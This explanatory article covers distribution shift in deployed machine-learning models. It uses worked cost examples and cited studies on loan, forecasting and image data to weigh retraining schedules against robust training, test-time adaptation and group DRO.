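# Robustness to distribution shift as a way to retrain models less often, and its limits

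## Why deployed models lose accuracy, and three ways to respond

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model is trained on a fixed set of past examples and then used for months or years. Customers, prices, fashions and language change in the meantime, and the model usually makes more mistakes. The standard remedy is to retrain the model on newer data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning (further training that starts from the existing model). The newer data must contain a training signal, which is usually a set of labels (correct answers) or, for a language model, new text. Retraining takes money and labour and carries some risk, so owners have good reason to do it less often. Two families of methods might allow this. Robust training aims to produce a model that stays accurate under shifts not represented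 in its training data. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model during use, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives.

### A loan model that ages

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a classifier to predict from a loan application whether the borrower would default. Using a dataset of about 1.35 million loans, they trained it on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year's new loans from 2010 to 2018. The classifier used ten features of each application, including income, debt, credit score and state. They evaluated it by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

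Without retraining, the classifier averaged 0.608 over the nine years, declining gradually after 2012. A version retrained every year on the previous three years of data averaged 0.661. Guessing scores 0.5, so the old model kept only about two thirds of the retrained model's advantage over guessing. Some of the gap may come from more data rather than newer data, because the comparison did not hold the number of training loans fixed. But the pattern is common in lending. *PDx* (2025) reports significant declines over time in peer-to-peer, small-business and car loan models that were not retrained.

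### What can change

Write X for the input (here, the application) and Y for the right answer (default or repayment). P(X) gives how often each sort of application arrives, P(Y) how often each outcome occurs, and P(Y | X) how likely each outcome is for a given application. The training data came from some joint distribution of X and Y, the original distribution, which splits into factors in two ways:

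P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The usual names for shifts follow from which factor moves.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. The lender starts advertising to students, so more applicants have short credit histories, but an applicant with any given file is exactly as risky as before.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Card fraud doubles, but each fraudulent purchase looks like last year's fraudulent purchases.
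- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. Lay-offs spread, and borrowers with the same income and credit score as last year's now default more often.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a rule of thumb for choosing between the assumptions. It is natural to assume covariate shift when the input causes the answer, and label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms.

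Label shift also changes P(Y | X), because a borrower with a given file is more likely to default when default is more common overall. It differs from concept shift because one correction fits every input. By Bayes' rule, each applicant's odds of default are multiplied by the new overall odds divided by the old. If the default rate rises from 10% to 20%, the overall odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. An applicant whose risk was 5% now has a risk of about 10.6%, and one whose risk was 10% now has a risk of 20%. The order of the applicants does not change, so a model can still rank them as well as before, even though all its probabilities are too low.

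Real credit data can show a similar pattern. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), three models if anything ranked later loans slightly better than loans from their training period. But their Brier scores, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, worsened by almost 0.05 on the later loans, which had a higher default rate.

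Concept shift is harder to deal with than the other kinds of shift. No single correction works for every case, repairing it generally takes new labels, and some concept shifts cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

Different kinds of shift also tend to occur together. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) splits a public set of card transactions into a training period and four later windows. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, depending on the window, and the fraud rate varied between 3.1% and 4.3%, so both the inputs and the class frequencies changed. To look for concept shift, a change in the link between features and fraud, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell old transactions from new ones, first without the fraud labels and then with them. If that link had changed, the labels should have helped the classifier. They did not, which is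 decent evidence against a large concept shift, although the test could miss a small one.

### Decay and staleness

A table of errors helps measure how much accuracy a model has lost with age. Let e(i, j) be the error of a model trained on data through period i and tested on held-out examples from period j. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar table to formulate the retraining decision. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses one with scores instead of errors and calls it a drift matrix. Each row follows one fixed model as it ages, and each column compares models of different ages on the same data. The diagonal entry e(j, j) is the error of a newly retrained model.

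Two quantities come out of the table, and people often confuse them. Decay is a model's score on its training period minus its average score on later periods. In terms of error:

decay(i) = average of e(i, j) over all later periods j − e(i, i)

Staleness is the error of an old model minus the error of a freshly retrained one, both measured on today's data:

staleness(i, j) = e(i, j) − e(j, j)

Decay compares one model on different data. Staleness compares different models on the same data. Here is an invented example, with errors in per cent:

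| Trained through | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Period 2 | – | 14 | 19 |
| Period 3 | – | – | 18 |

The oldest model's error doubles, from 10% to 20%, and its decay is (15 + 20)/2 − 10 = 7.5 points. Retraining would recover only 2 points in period 3, because the fresh model still gets 18% wrong. That 2-point gap is the staleness. The other 8 points of the increase come from the data getting harder. If the bottom-right entry were 10 instead of 18, the decay would still be 7.5 points, but the staleness would be 10. Anyone deciding when to retrain needs to know the staleness, but a dashboard that tracks one model's error over time shows only the decay.

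Data can get harder without making the model out of date. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023), which treats staleness as a cost to weigh against the cost of retraining, sketches a simple case. The labelled data stay the same, but the cases that users submit drift towards the boundary between the classes, where mistakes are common. Errors rise, but retraining would not help because the same labelled data would produce the same model.

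Something similar happens in Yearbook, a standard test set of American high-school portraits from across the twentieth century, where the task is to tell male from female students. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), one model scored about 99% on photographs from its own period, around 1970, and 77% on later ones. That 77% was about nine tenths of the accuracy of models retrained on the later periods, which puts the retrained models near 86%, so less than half of the 22-point drop came from the model being out of date. The rest arose because the two classes were harder to tell apart in the later photographs.

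In a starker case, the F1 of Ozechi's fraud detector fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, where the best refitted detector reached only 0.22. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of frauds caught.

A model's score can also rise over time even when training on newer data would improve it further. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, gave every model in a comparison the same number of training examples, to separate the effect of the data's age from that of its amount. They used the pretrained language model RoBERTa to mark names of people, places and organisations in tweets. A version trained on tweets from 2014 scored an F1 of 67.5 (out of 100) on tweets from 2015 and 77.8 on tweets from 2019. The 2019 tweets were presumably easier, since every version they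 tested jumped by about ten points that year. A version trained on 2018 tweets still did better on the 2019 tweets, scoring 80.0. On another task, restoring capital letters in newspaper text, the score fell by 3.1 points over the years, and newer training data recovered only 1.2 of them.

Comparing models by their decay can also be misleading. On Yearbook, Holzinger and Colletti found that convolutional networks, which pick up local visual detail, lost almost 14 points on later years, falling from 93% to 79% accuracy. The steadiest of their models, a small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure, lost about 7 points, falling from 69% to 62%. The convolutional networks decayed about twice as much but were still far more accurate on average over the later years. Their lead shrank as the photographs got further from the training years, and it was gone by the most distant years.

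### Three responses

Robust training does its work before deployment. In its formal version, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey, the developer replaces the single training distribution with an uncertainty set U, a collection of distributions that the model might face. Training then looks for the weights θ that do best in the worst case:

minimise over θ: the largest value, over all Q in U, of the average loss of θ on Q

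A radius controls how far the set extends around the training data. At radius zero, the set contains only the training data, so the method is ordinary training. A larger radius covers larger shifts and makes the method more pessimistic.

Test-time adaptation responds to shift after it occurs, by updating the model's weights as each batch of inputs arrives. Some methods make the model's predictions on the batch more confident, while others train on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, say these methods extend a model's life but call them "only a temporary solution". Under severe shift or long use, the model can collapse, predicting only a few classes whatever the input. Such failures often go unnoticed because there are no labels to check the predictions against.

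Retraining can deal with concept shift directly because it uses evidence of what the right answers are now. But it is slow, since a lender learns who defaulted only after borrowers have had time to default. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the stale model keeps making predictions until its replacement is in service. The new model also needs its own approval, and Rahman and Tabassum note that a sharp change in a lender's scores can send its cut-off rules back to risk committees and regulators.

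| | Robust training | Test-time adaptation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | The original training data, plus an assumption about likely shifts | The stream of inputs in use | Newer data with the training signal |
| New labels | None | None | Yes (new text for a language model) |
| When the weights change | Once, before deployment | During use, often with every batch | At each retraining |
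| What needs checking again | Nothing in the model itself; only whether the shift has outgrown the assumption | The changing model, continuously | The whole new model, before it replaces the old one |

An organisation can validate a robust model once because the model does not change, but an adapting model changes after every batch and needs continued monitoring. This extra work, covered in the row on checking, is easy to overlook, and it offsets part of the work saved on retraining.

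### How large is a shift?

Regol and colleagues observe that robust and adaptive methods can handle only a limited amount of shift. Stating that limit requires a way to measure shift. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of shift, each with its own measure. The values of the examples can change, or the examples can stay the same and become more or less common.

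The Wasserstein distance between the old and new data is like the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If every applicant's income rises by 100 dollars, the distance between the old and new incomes is 100 dollars.

A density-ratio divergence measures reweighting. For each sort of input x, take the ratio of its new frequency q(x) to its old frequency p(x), penalise ratios that differ from 1, and average:

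D(Q, P) = Σ p(x) · φ(q(x) / p(x)), with φ convex and φ(1) = 0

Setting φ(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, and φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If 80% of applicants used to be salaried and 20% self-employed, and the split is now 60 to 40, the ratios are 0.75 and 2, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25.

The measures can disagree completely. In the income example, suppose none of the new incomes exactly matches an old one. The Wasserstein distance is still only 100 dollars, but no reweighting of the old data can produce the new, since an income that never occurred would need an infinite weight. Photographs often have this problem, which is why *Seq-to-Final* (2024) measures shift between sets of images with a Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. Unlike density ratios, however, the Wasserstein distance requires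 someone to choose how to measure the distance between two records. For loan files, that means deciding how many dollars of income equal ten points of credit score, and a different choice gives a different result.

Neither number measures how much a shift harms a model. Computed on inputs alone, both are exactly zero for a pure concept shift, however many predictions it makes wrong, and computing them on inputs and answers together requires new labels. A large shift can also be harmless. Most of the features in Ozechi's transactions had shifted, yet a fraud classifier trained with labels from the first period showed no significant drop in performance in any later window. Blanchet and colleagues therefore look for the smallest shift, in movement and reweighting combined, that would push a given model's loss past a chosen limit.

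## When postponing retraining saves more than it costs

The size of a shift cannot settle when to retrain, because large shifts are sometimes harmless. The owner of a model has to weigh the cost of its mistakes against the cost of retraining, and both costs must be in the same unit. Regol and colleagues divide time into T periods, such as months. They add up the model's error in each period, plus a fixed charge α for each retraining:

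total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ e(m(t), t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Again, e(i, j) is the error in period j of a model trained on data through period i, and m(t) is the training period of the model in use at time t. The charge α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions a month, loses 5 dollars on each mistake and spends 25,000 dollars on each retraining. Getting every prediction in a month wrong would cost 50,000 dollars, so α is 0.5, and a retraining has to prevent 5,000 mistakes to pay for itself.

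Even a model retrained in every period would make some mistakes. For a given way of training, their total is the same whatever the schedule, so only the extra mistakes caused by staleness affect which schedule is cheapest. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis therefore count only these extra mistakes in their Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), which weighs estimated staleness against the cost of retraining. To estimate staleness, CARA measures the old model's mistakes on newly labelled data, giving most weight to examples that resemble the cases users now submit, and subtracts its mistakes on its own training data, weighted in the same way. In their example, a property firm's customers ask for price predictions only for mansions. If the prices of studio flats change and those of mansions do not, the old model does worse on the new data as a whole, but retraining would hardly improve the predictions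 customers want.

CARA has three versions. The first retrains the model when its current staleness passes a threshold, the second when its accumulated staleness does, and the third at a fixed interval. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have cost the least on past data.

### A limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also give an upper bound on r*, the number of retrainings in the cheapest schedule:

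r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the largest difference in error, on any one period's data, between two models trained one period apart. Adding one retraining to the best schedule with r retrainings produces a model that can serve in at most T − r periods and be at most T − r periods newer than the model it replaces. The extra retraining therefore prevents errors worth at most L(T − r)². Once this bound is below α, another retraining cannot lower the total cost.

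The published formula can give a bound that is one too low. For example, if the old model gets 50% wrong in a single period, a fresh one would get 10% wrong, and α is 0.1, retraining is clearly worthwhile. But L is 0.4, so the formula gives a bound of 1 − √0.25 = 0.5, which would rule out retraining. Adding 1 to the right-hand side fixes the bound.

The bound is also loose because it assumes the maximum gain in every remaining period. Suppose staleness grows by one percentage point a month for 12 months and α is 0.5. The formula allows up to four retrainings, but the best schedule has none, because a single retraining at mid-year would prevent errors worth only 0.42, which is less than α. On one of the synthetic datasets that Regol and colleagues built, the formula rules out retraining only when α exceeds 0.96, although the ideal schedule has no retrainings once α reaches about 0.5. Even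 there, they had to estimate L from the data. The bound can occasionally show that retraining isn't worthwhile, but it can't determine when to retrain.

### What goes into the cost of a retraining

Besides computing, α includes the work of collecting, cleaning and labeling the new data, and the specialist work of putting the new model into service. Regol and colleagues expect α to be high for large language models and for high-stakes uses that need extensive validation, and low for fine-tuning a small model.

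A new model can also get cases wrong that the old one handled correctly, which is called a regression. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) groups possible regressions with computing and deployment risk as "churn cost", which the owner bears even if the world has not changed and the retraining was unnecessary. To catch regressions before release, teams also have to maintain a set of test cases that every new version must pass.

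Retraining a regulated product adds the cost of review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices, in which the manufacturer describes in advance the modifications it expects to make to a model and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each. This replaces part of the cost of every retraining with a single upfront cost, which lowers α and makes frequent retraining more attractive. In practice, the plans work less smoothly. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, report that audits of old and recent submissions keep finding gaps in the technical details needed to evaluate a model and its changes. In the European Union, a change that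 counts as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act may alter how the law classifies a high-risk system.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) assigns separate costs to retraining, alerting staff and going back to an earlier model. An owner who considers only retraining or doing nothing may pay for retraining when a cheaper response would have been enough.

### How much a slower decline is worth

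The following calculation is this reference's own, and its figures are invented. Suppose staleness grows steadily by s per month and the owner retrains every τ months. Average staleness over the interval is sτ/2, and retraining costs α/τ per month. Compared with a model that is always fresh and costs nothing to retrain, the owner pays

extra cost per month = α/τ + sτ/2

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

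best interval τ = √(2α/s), extra cost = √(2αs)

With α = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the best interval is 10 months and the extra cost is 0.10, or 10 points, where one point is the cost of getting 1% of a month's predictions wrong. Retraining accounts for 5 of the 10 points and avoidable mistakes for the rest.

Robust training is meant to lower s. If it halves s to 0.005, the best retraining interval becomes about 14 months and the extra cost falls to about 0.071, a saving of about 2.9 points. The robust method is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the initial error by less than that.

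Very little of this saving comes from the longer interval:

| Model | Retraining interval | Retraining cost per month (points) | Average staleness (points) | Extra cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary | 14 months | 3.6 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Half the staleness growth | 10 months | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Half the staleness growth | 14 months | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

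An owner who kept the 10-month schedule would save 2.5 of the 2.9 points because the robust model makes fewer mistakes late in each interval. An owner who only wanted to retrain every 14 months could do so with the ordinary model for an extra 0.6 points. Costs change slowly around the best interval, and even waiting twice as long raises the extra cost by only a quarter.

When retraining is cheap, a robust method can lose less accuracy before it stops being worthwhile. With α = 0.02, the ordinary model's best interval is 2 months and its extra cost is 2 points. Halving s, the growth rate of staleness, then saves only about 0.6 points, and few robust methods are likely to lose less accuracy than that. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of s, so a method must cut s to a quarter to double the interval.

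Robustness is more valuable when labels arrive late. If labels take three months to arrive, every new model is already three months out of date when it is deployed, however often it is retrained. That adds 3 points to the ordinary model's cost and 1.5 to the robust one's, so the break-even penalty rises from 2.9 to 4.4 points.

The formula assumes that staleness grows steadily. If a new law suddenly adds 5 points of staleness and nothing changes afterwards, one retraining recovers its cost in 10 months at α = 0.5, and further retraining gains nothing.

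### Working to an error ceiling

Some owners retrain when the error reaches a fixed ceiling. In another invented example, the ceiling is 15%, and the ordinary model's error starts at 8% and rises one point a month, so the model lasts 7 months. A robust model whose error rises half as fast lasts 10 months if it starts 2 points worse, at 10%, but only 4 months if it starts 5 points worse, at 13%. The robust model lasts longer than the ordinary one only if it starts less than 3.5 points worse.

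A model that needs retraining less often can still have a higher total cost. The ordinary model's error averages 11.5% over its 7 months, and the better robust model's averages 12.5% over its 10 months. With α = 0.5 and retraining costs included, the monthly totals are about 18.6 points for the ordinary model and 17.5 for the robust one. With α = 0.1, they are about 12.9 and 13.5, so the robust model's total is higher.

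When the data are getting harder, a ceiling also leads the owner to retrain more and more often while each retraining achieves less, because the ceiling applies to total error, including the part that retraining can't remove. Suppose half of each month's one-point rise would affect a fresh model too. The first retraining, after 7 months, brings the error down to 11.5% instead of 8%. The new model reaches the ceiling after 3.5 months, and its successor after less than two. By month 14, even a new model starts at the 15% ceiling.

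### Drift alarms that ignore cost

*When to Retrain* notes that production systems commonly retrain at fixed intervals, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated methods work better. The main alternative is a drift alarm, a statistical test that triggers retraining when it detects a change in the data or in the model's errors.

Regol and colleagues compared alarms with cost-aware rules on seven datasets. Five were real: electricity prices, flight delays, hotel and restaurant reviews, video game reviews, and wild animal photographs. Two were synthetic, one with covariate shift and one with concept shift. Each test had eight periods in which to retrain or wait. The lowest achievable cost is that of the ideal schedule, worked out afterwards with full knowledge of every error.

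Their own method, UPF, forecasts how accurate current and future models will be. It starts with only 21 past scores, so it uses simple linear regression and keeps track of how uncertain each forecast is. It then compares a pessimistic estimate of the total cost with and without retraining, namely the level that the cost should stay below 95% of the time. On the electricity data, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall, the averages were:

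| Rule | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal schedule | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold version | 0.33 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

The ADWIN alarm led to one retraining on average regardless of the retraining cost α, because its test doesn't use α. At α = 0.9, it raised accuracy to 70%, against 66% for the ideal schedule. But each retraining cost 0.9 and prevented errors worth only about 0.3, so retraining wasn't worthwhile even if the data had shifted.

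Adjusting an alarm's sensitivity does not solve this, since the owner has no way to know which setting suits a given α. On the synthetic covariate-shift data, one setting of another alarm, KSWIN, had an average cost 7% above the ideal, while a more sensitive setting cost more than two and a half times the ideal. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* proposes calculating the threshold from the costs instead, by retraining when the probability of a real shift exceeds the churn cost divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If an unnecessary retraining costs 0.5 and missing a real shift would cost 2, the threshold is 25%. Reducing the retraining cost to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 5%.

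UPF had the lowest cost of the practical rules on six of the seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on flight delays. The advantage was sometimes tiny, as on the hotel and restaurant reviews, where UPF, CARA and the better alarms were within 1% of one another. The α at which retraining stopped being worthwhile ranged from about 0.1 for both sets of reviews to about 1 for electricity and wildlife. An owner does not need to know α exactly. On the game reviews, only a large error in α raised the cost of UPF or CARA by more than 1%, which fits the flat cost curve in the calculation above.

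Timing can matter even when the number of retrainings is fixed. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) treats retraining as a series of decisions made while labels are still arriving. Its learned policy did better than a fixed schedule that retrained at a matching rate.

### Forecasts that barely age

In retail forecasting, a model's owner may lose little by waiting to retrain. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on daily sales of Walmart products and weekly sales from 46 online retailers. A global model is one model trained on many time series at once, here the sales of thousands of products. Zanotti varied the retraining interval from one week to one year. At the one-year interval, the models were not retrained during the test.

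For most models, the error of single-number forecasts rose by less than 5% even without retraining, and on the weekly data retraining less often sometimes improved the forecasts. Forecasts of a range of outcomes, which retailers use to set safety stock, were more sensitive to less frequent retraining. On the daily data they worsened steadily as the interval between retrainings grew, by up to 5% or 6%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. Computing time fell less for neural networks on the daily data, levelling off at about half.

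Zanotti concludes that retraining less often saves money at little or no loss of accuracy. This is convincing for the weekly data, where retraining less often could reduce both computing costs and errors. It is less clear for the daily data, because Zanotti prices computing but not forecast errors. For a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that the computing for forecasts costs about 750,000 dollars with weekly retraining and about 250,000 dollars with none. Such a retailer could easily lose more than the difference if its stock forecasts became 5% worse. Without a price for errors, we can't calculate α or determine the cheapest retraining interval.

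*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) added daily series from finance, industry and other fields. It also measured how much the forecast for a given date changes from one update to the next. Frequent retraining can cause large revisions, which disrupt supply plans but don't show up in accuracy scores. When models were retrained less often, single-number forecasts were at least as stable, and often more stable, while their errors again rose by less than 5%.

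The result does not extend to every kind of model. Zanotti also tested exponential smoothing, a classical method that fits a separate model to each series, and on the Walmart data its accuracy fell steadily as it was retrained less often. A global model may stay accurate for longer because it learns patterns that many products share. Zanotti also notes that demand in both retail datasets was stable, without concept shift, so the results are weak evidence about markets where customers' behaviour changes.

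### Fewer retrainings for a loan model

Loan defaults are a harder test, because yearly retraining clearly helped there. Rahman and Tabassum compared their static and yearly retrained classifiers with two cheaper policies. One kept the old classifier and recalibrated it every year, adjusting its probabilities to match recent default rates without changing how it ranked borrowers. The other retrained or recalibrated only when a measure of shift, and in some cases the model's own scores, passed set thresholds. They assumed that a retraining costs 5 units and a recalibration 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates.

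| Policy, 2010–2018 | Cost (units) | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Yearly recalibration | 9 | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Selective updates | 12 | 0.641 | 0.032 |
| Yearly retraining | 45 | 0.661 | 0.025 |

Selective updating cut the cost by about 73% compared with yearly retraining. It also lost more than a third of the AUC that yearly retraining had gained over the static model, a loss Rahman and Tabassum call modest. Whether the saving is worth that loss depends on how much a badly ranked borrower costs the lender, which their cost units do not include.

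Recalibration alone closed almost nine tenths of the gap in calibration error between the static and yearly retrained models, at a fifth of the cost, but it did not improve AUC. It may be enough for a lender whose predicted probabilities are too low for all borrowers, but the lender has to retrain if the model has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. Yearly recalibration also made calibration vary more from year to year, probably because each adjustment reflected the quirks of a single year's loans.

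The 73% figure is probably optimistic. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 combinations of thresholds and picked one by its results on the same nine years they used to evaluate it. A lender would have had to choose the thresholds in advance. Their accounting is also inconsistent. They describe the selective policy as one retraining and two recalibrations, which comes to 7 units on their scale. Their total of 12 makes sense if it includes an initial training, but the static policy's total of 0 excludes that. The experiment also treats each year's defaults as known by the start of the next year, when many borrowers would still be repaying. Slower labels would probably weaken every policy that relies on them, especially yearly retraining.

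### What a robust method has to beat

A model's owner can retrain less often just by waiting longer, without a new method. In retail forecasting, this reduced accuracy only slightly, and in lending, a few well-timed updates kept most of the benefit of yearly retraining. A robust method should therefore be judged by whether it costs less than an ordinary model retrained on that model's own best schedule. Comparing it with an ordinary model that is never retrained, or is retrained far too often, makes it look better than it is.

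The comparison also has to separate the effect of a stale model from the effect of harder data. Iovine and colleagues do this by dividing an old model's accuracy on a given period by the accuracy of a fresh model trained on that period. From this ratio they derive the Stability Horizon, the longest time after training at which the old model still reaches a chosen share of the fresh model's accuracy. This is the closest their work comes to measuring a retraining interval. Their Drift Horizon is less useful for this purpose because it marks when a model's accuracy has moved far enough from its level in the training period, which harder data alone can cause.

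On Yearbook, a dataset of high-school portraits, old models were on average 96% to 98% as accurate as fresh ones, whichever training method Iovine and colleagues used. In an average year, a robust method can therefore prevent only a very small loss of accuracy, although the losses were much larger in the worst years.

They also used satellite images from different years, where the task is to identify how people use the land, and here a longer horizon was misleading. They set the required share at a lenient 60% and could follow each model for at most six years. Ordinary training had an average Stability Horizon of 4.5 years, and CORAL, which trains a model to represent data from different sources in a similar way, had one of 4.9 years. But the ratio compares each method with fresh models of its own kind, and CORAL's fresh models were slightly less accurate to begin with. In the years after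 training, CORAL averaged 24.8% accuracy and ordinary training 25.7%, so an owner who chose CORAL for its longer horizon would have ended up with a model that made slightly more mistakes.

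## Training a model to withstand shift

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data, so rare cases have little influence on the model. If those cases later become common, the model makes more errors. Robust training minimises a different quantity, in the hope that the model can go longer without retraining.

### Training against the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the worst-case training described earlier. With an uncertainty set of radius ρ around the original distribution P, and a measure D of how far another distribution Q lies from it, training solves

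minimise over θ: sup of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss of a model with weights θ on an input x whose right answer is y, E_Q is the average under Q, and sup means the largest value. The procedure alternates between the data and the model:

1. Hold the model fixed and find the distribution in the set on which its average loss is highest.
2. Hold that distribution fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss on it.
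3. Repeat until the worst-case loss stops falling.

If D is the chi-squared divergence, the first step has a simple solution. The worst distribution makes each example more common in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the average. As long as no example would need a negative weight, the worst-case loss is

average loss + √(ρ × variance of the loss)

If a model gets 10% of cases wrong and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the variance of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For ρ = 0.25, which was the divergence when self-employed applicants went from 20% to 40% of the total, the worst-case error is 0.1 + √(0.25 × 0.09) = 0.25, or 25%. The error rises this much because the worst distribution makes the cases the model gets wrong two and a half times as common.

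Suppose training brings that 25% down to 20%. The error is then at most 20% under every distribution in the set, and the developer does not have to predict which one will occur. The bound does not hold outside the set, where the loss may be only slightly higher just beyond the radius but can be far higher on inputs that never occurred in training. No distribution in a chi-squared set includes such inputs, whatever the radius, because these distributions only make existing examples more or less common.

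A larger radius covers more possible future distributions, but many of them are absurd. At ρ = 9, the worst distribution for the model above consists entirely of cases it gets wrong. Many of those will be borrowers who looked safe and then lost their jobs, and no amount of training on them would make them predictable. If similar applicants sometimes repay and sometimes default, the best model against a wide enough set of distributions predicts a 50% risk of default for everyone. That model is useless to a lender because it doesn't distinguish between applicants, but its log loss, a standard measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, is about 0.69 under every distribution, so no shift can increase it.

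Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make the same objection to wide sets. They also note that a very small radius that shrinks as the number of examples grows mostly protects against overfitting. A useful radius lies somewhere in between, but data from before the shift isn't enough to determine it.

### Groups instead of a radius

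Sagawa and colleagues use a set that is wide but allows fewer kinds of change. The developer divides the training data into m known groups, such as salaried and self-employed applicants, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

Q = q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m, with no q negative and all of them adding up to 1

The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group. Training against every mixture therefore reduces to lowering the highest group loss. This version, called group DRO, requires a group label for each training example, but the finished model can handle new cases without one.

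*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) outlines the simplest way to do this, which is to train at each step only on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, so theirs shifts its attention gradually. It gives each group a weight q_g and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example (x, y) from it.
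2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ(θ; x, y)), where η_q is a small step size, so a higher loss raises the weight more.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move θ in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by a step proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η_q is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, ten draws from each group would change the weights to 31% and 69%. The extra computing time is under 5%.

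Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" usually go with contradiction. These were the accuracies on new examples, in per cent:

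| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO achieved this only with strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With default settings, the networks got almost every training example right and every group's training loss was close to zero, which left group DRO with almost nothing to correct. On CelebA, it scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. The guarantee covers the training loss, which a large network can lower by memorising the 56 waterbirds on land.

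A simpler method, drawing equally often from every group, came close on two of the tasks, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

### When the minority grows

Whether a model with more even error rates across groups saves money depends on how much the groups' shares of the data change. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the data. A model trained the ordinary way errs on 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while one trained with a group-robust method errs on 12% of the majority and 18% of the minority.

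| Minority share | Ordinary error (%) | Group-robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (today) | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| 24% | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| 100% | 40.0 | 18.0 |

The robust model's error is 4.1 points higher today. With a minority share of m, its error is 12 + 6m and the other model's is 5 + 35m, so the two are equal when m is 7/29, or about 24%.

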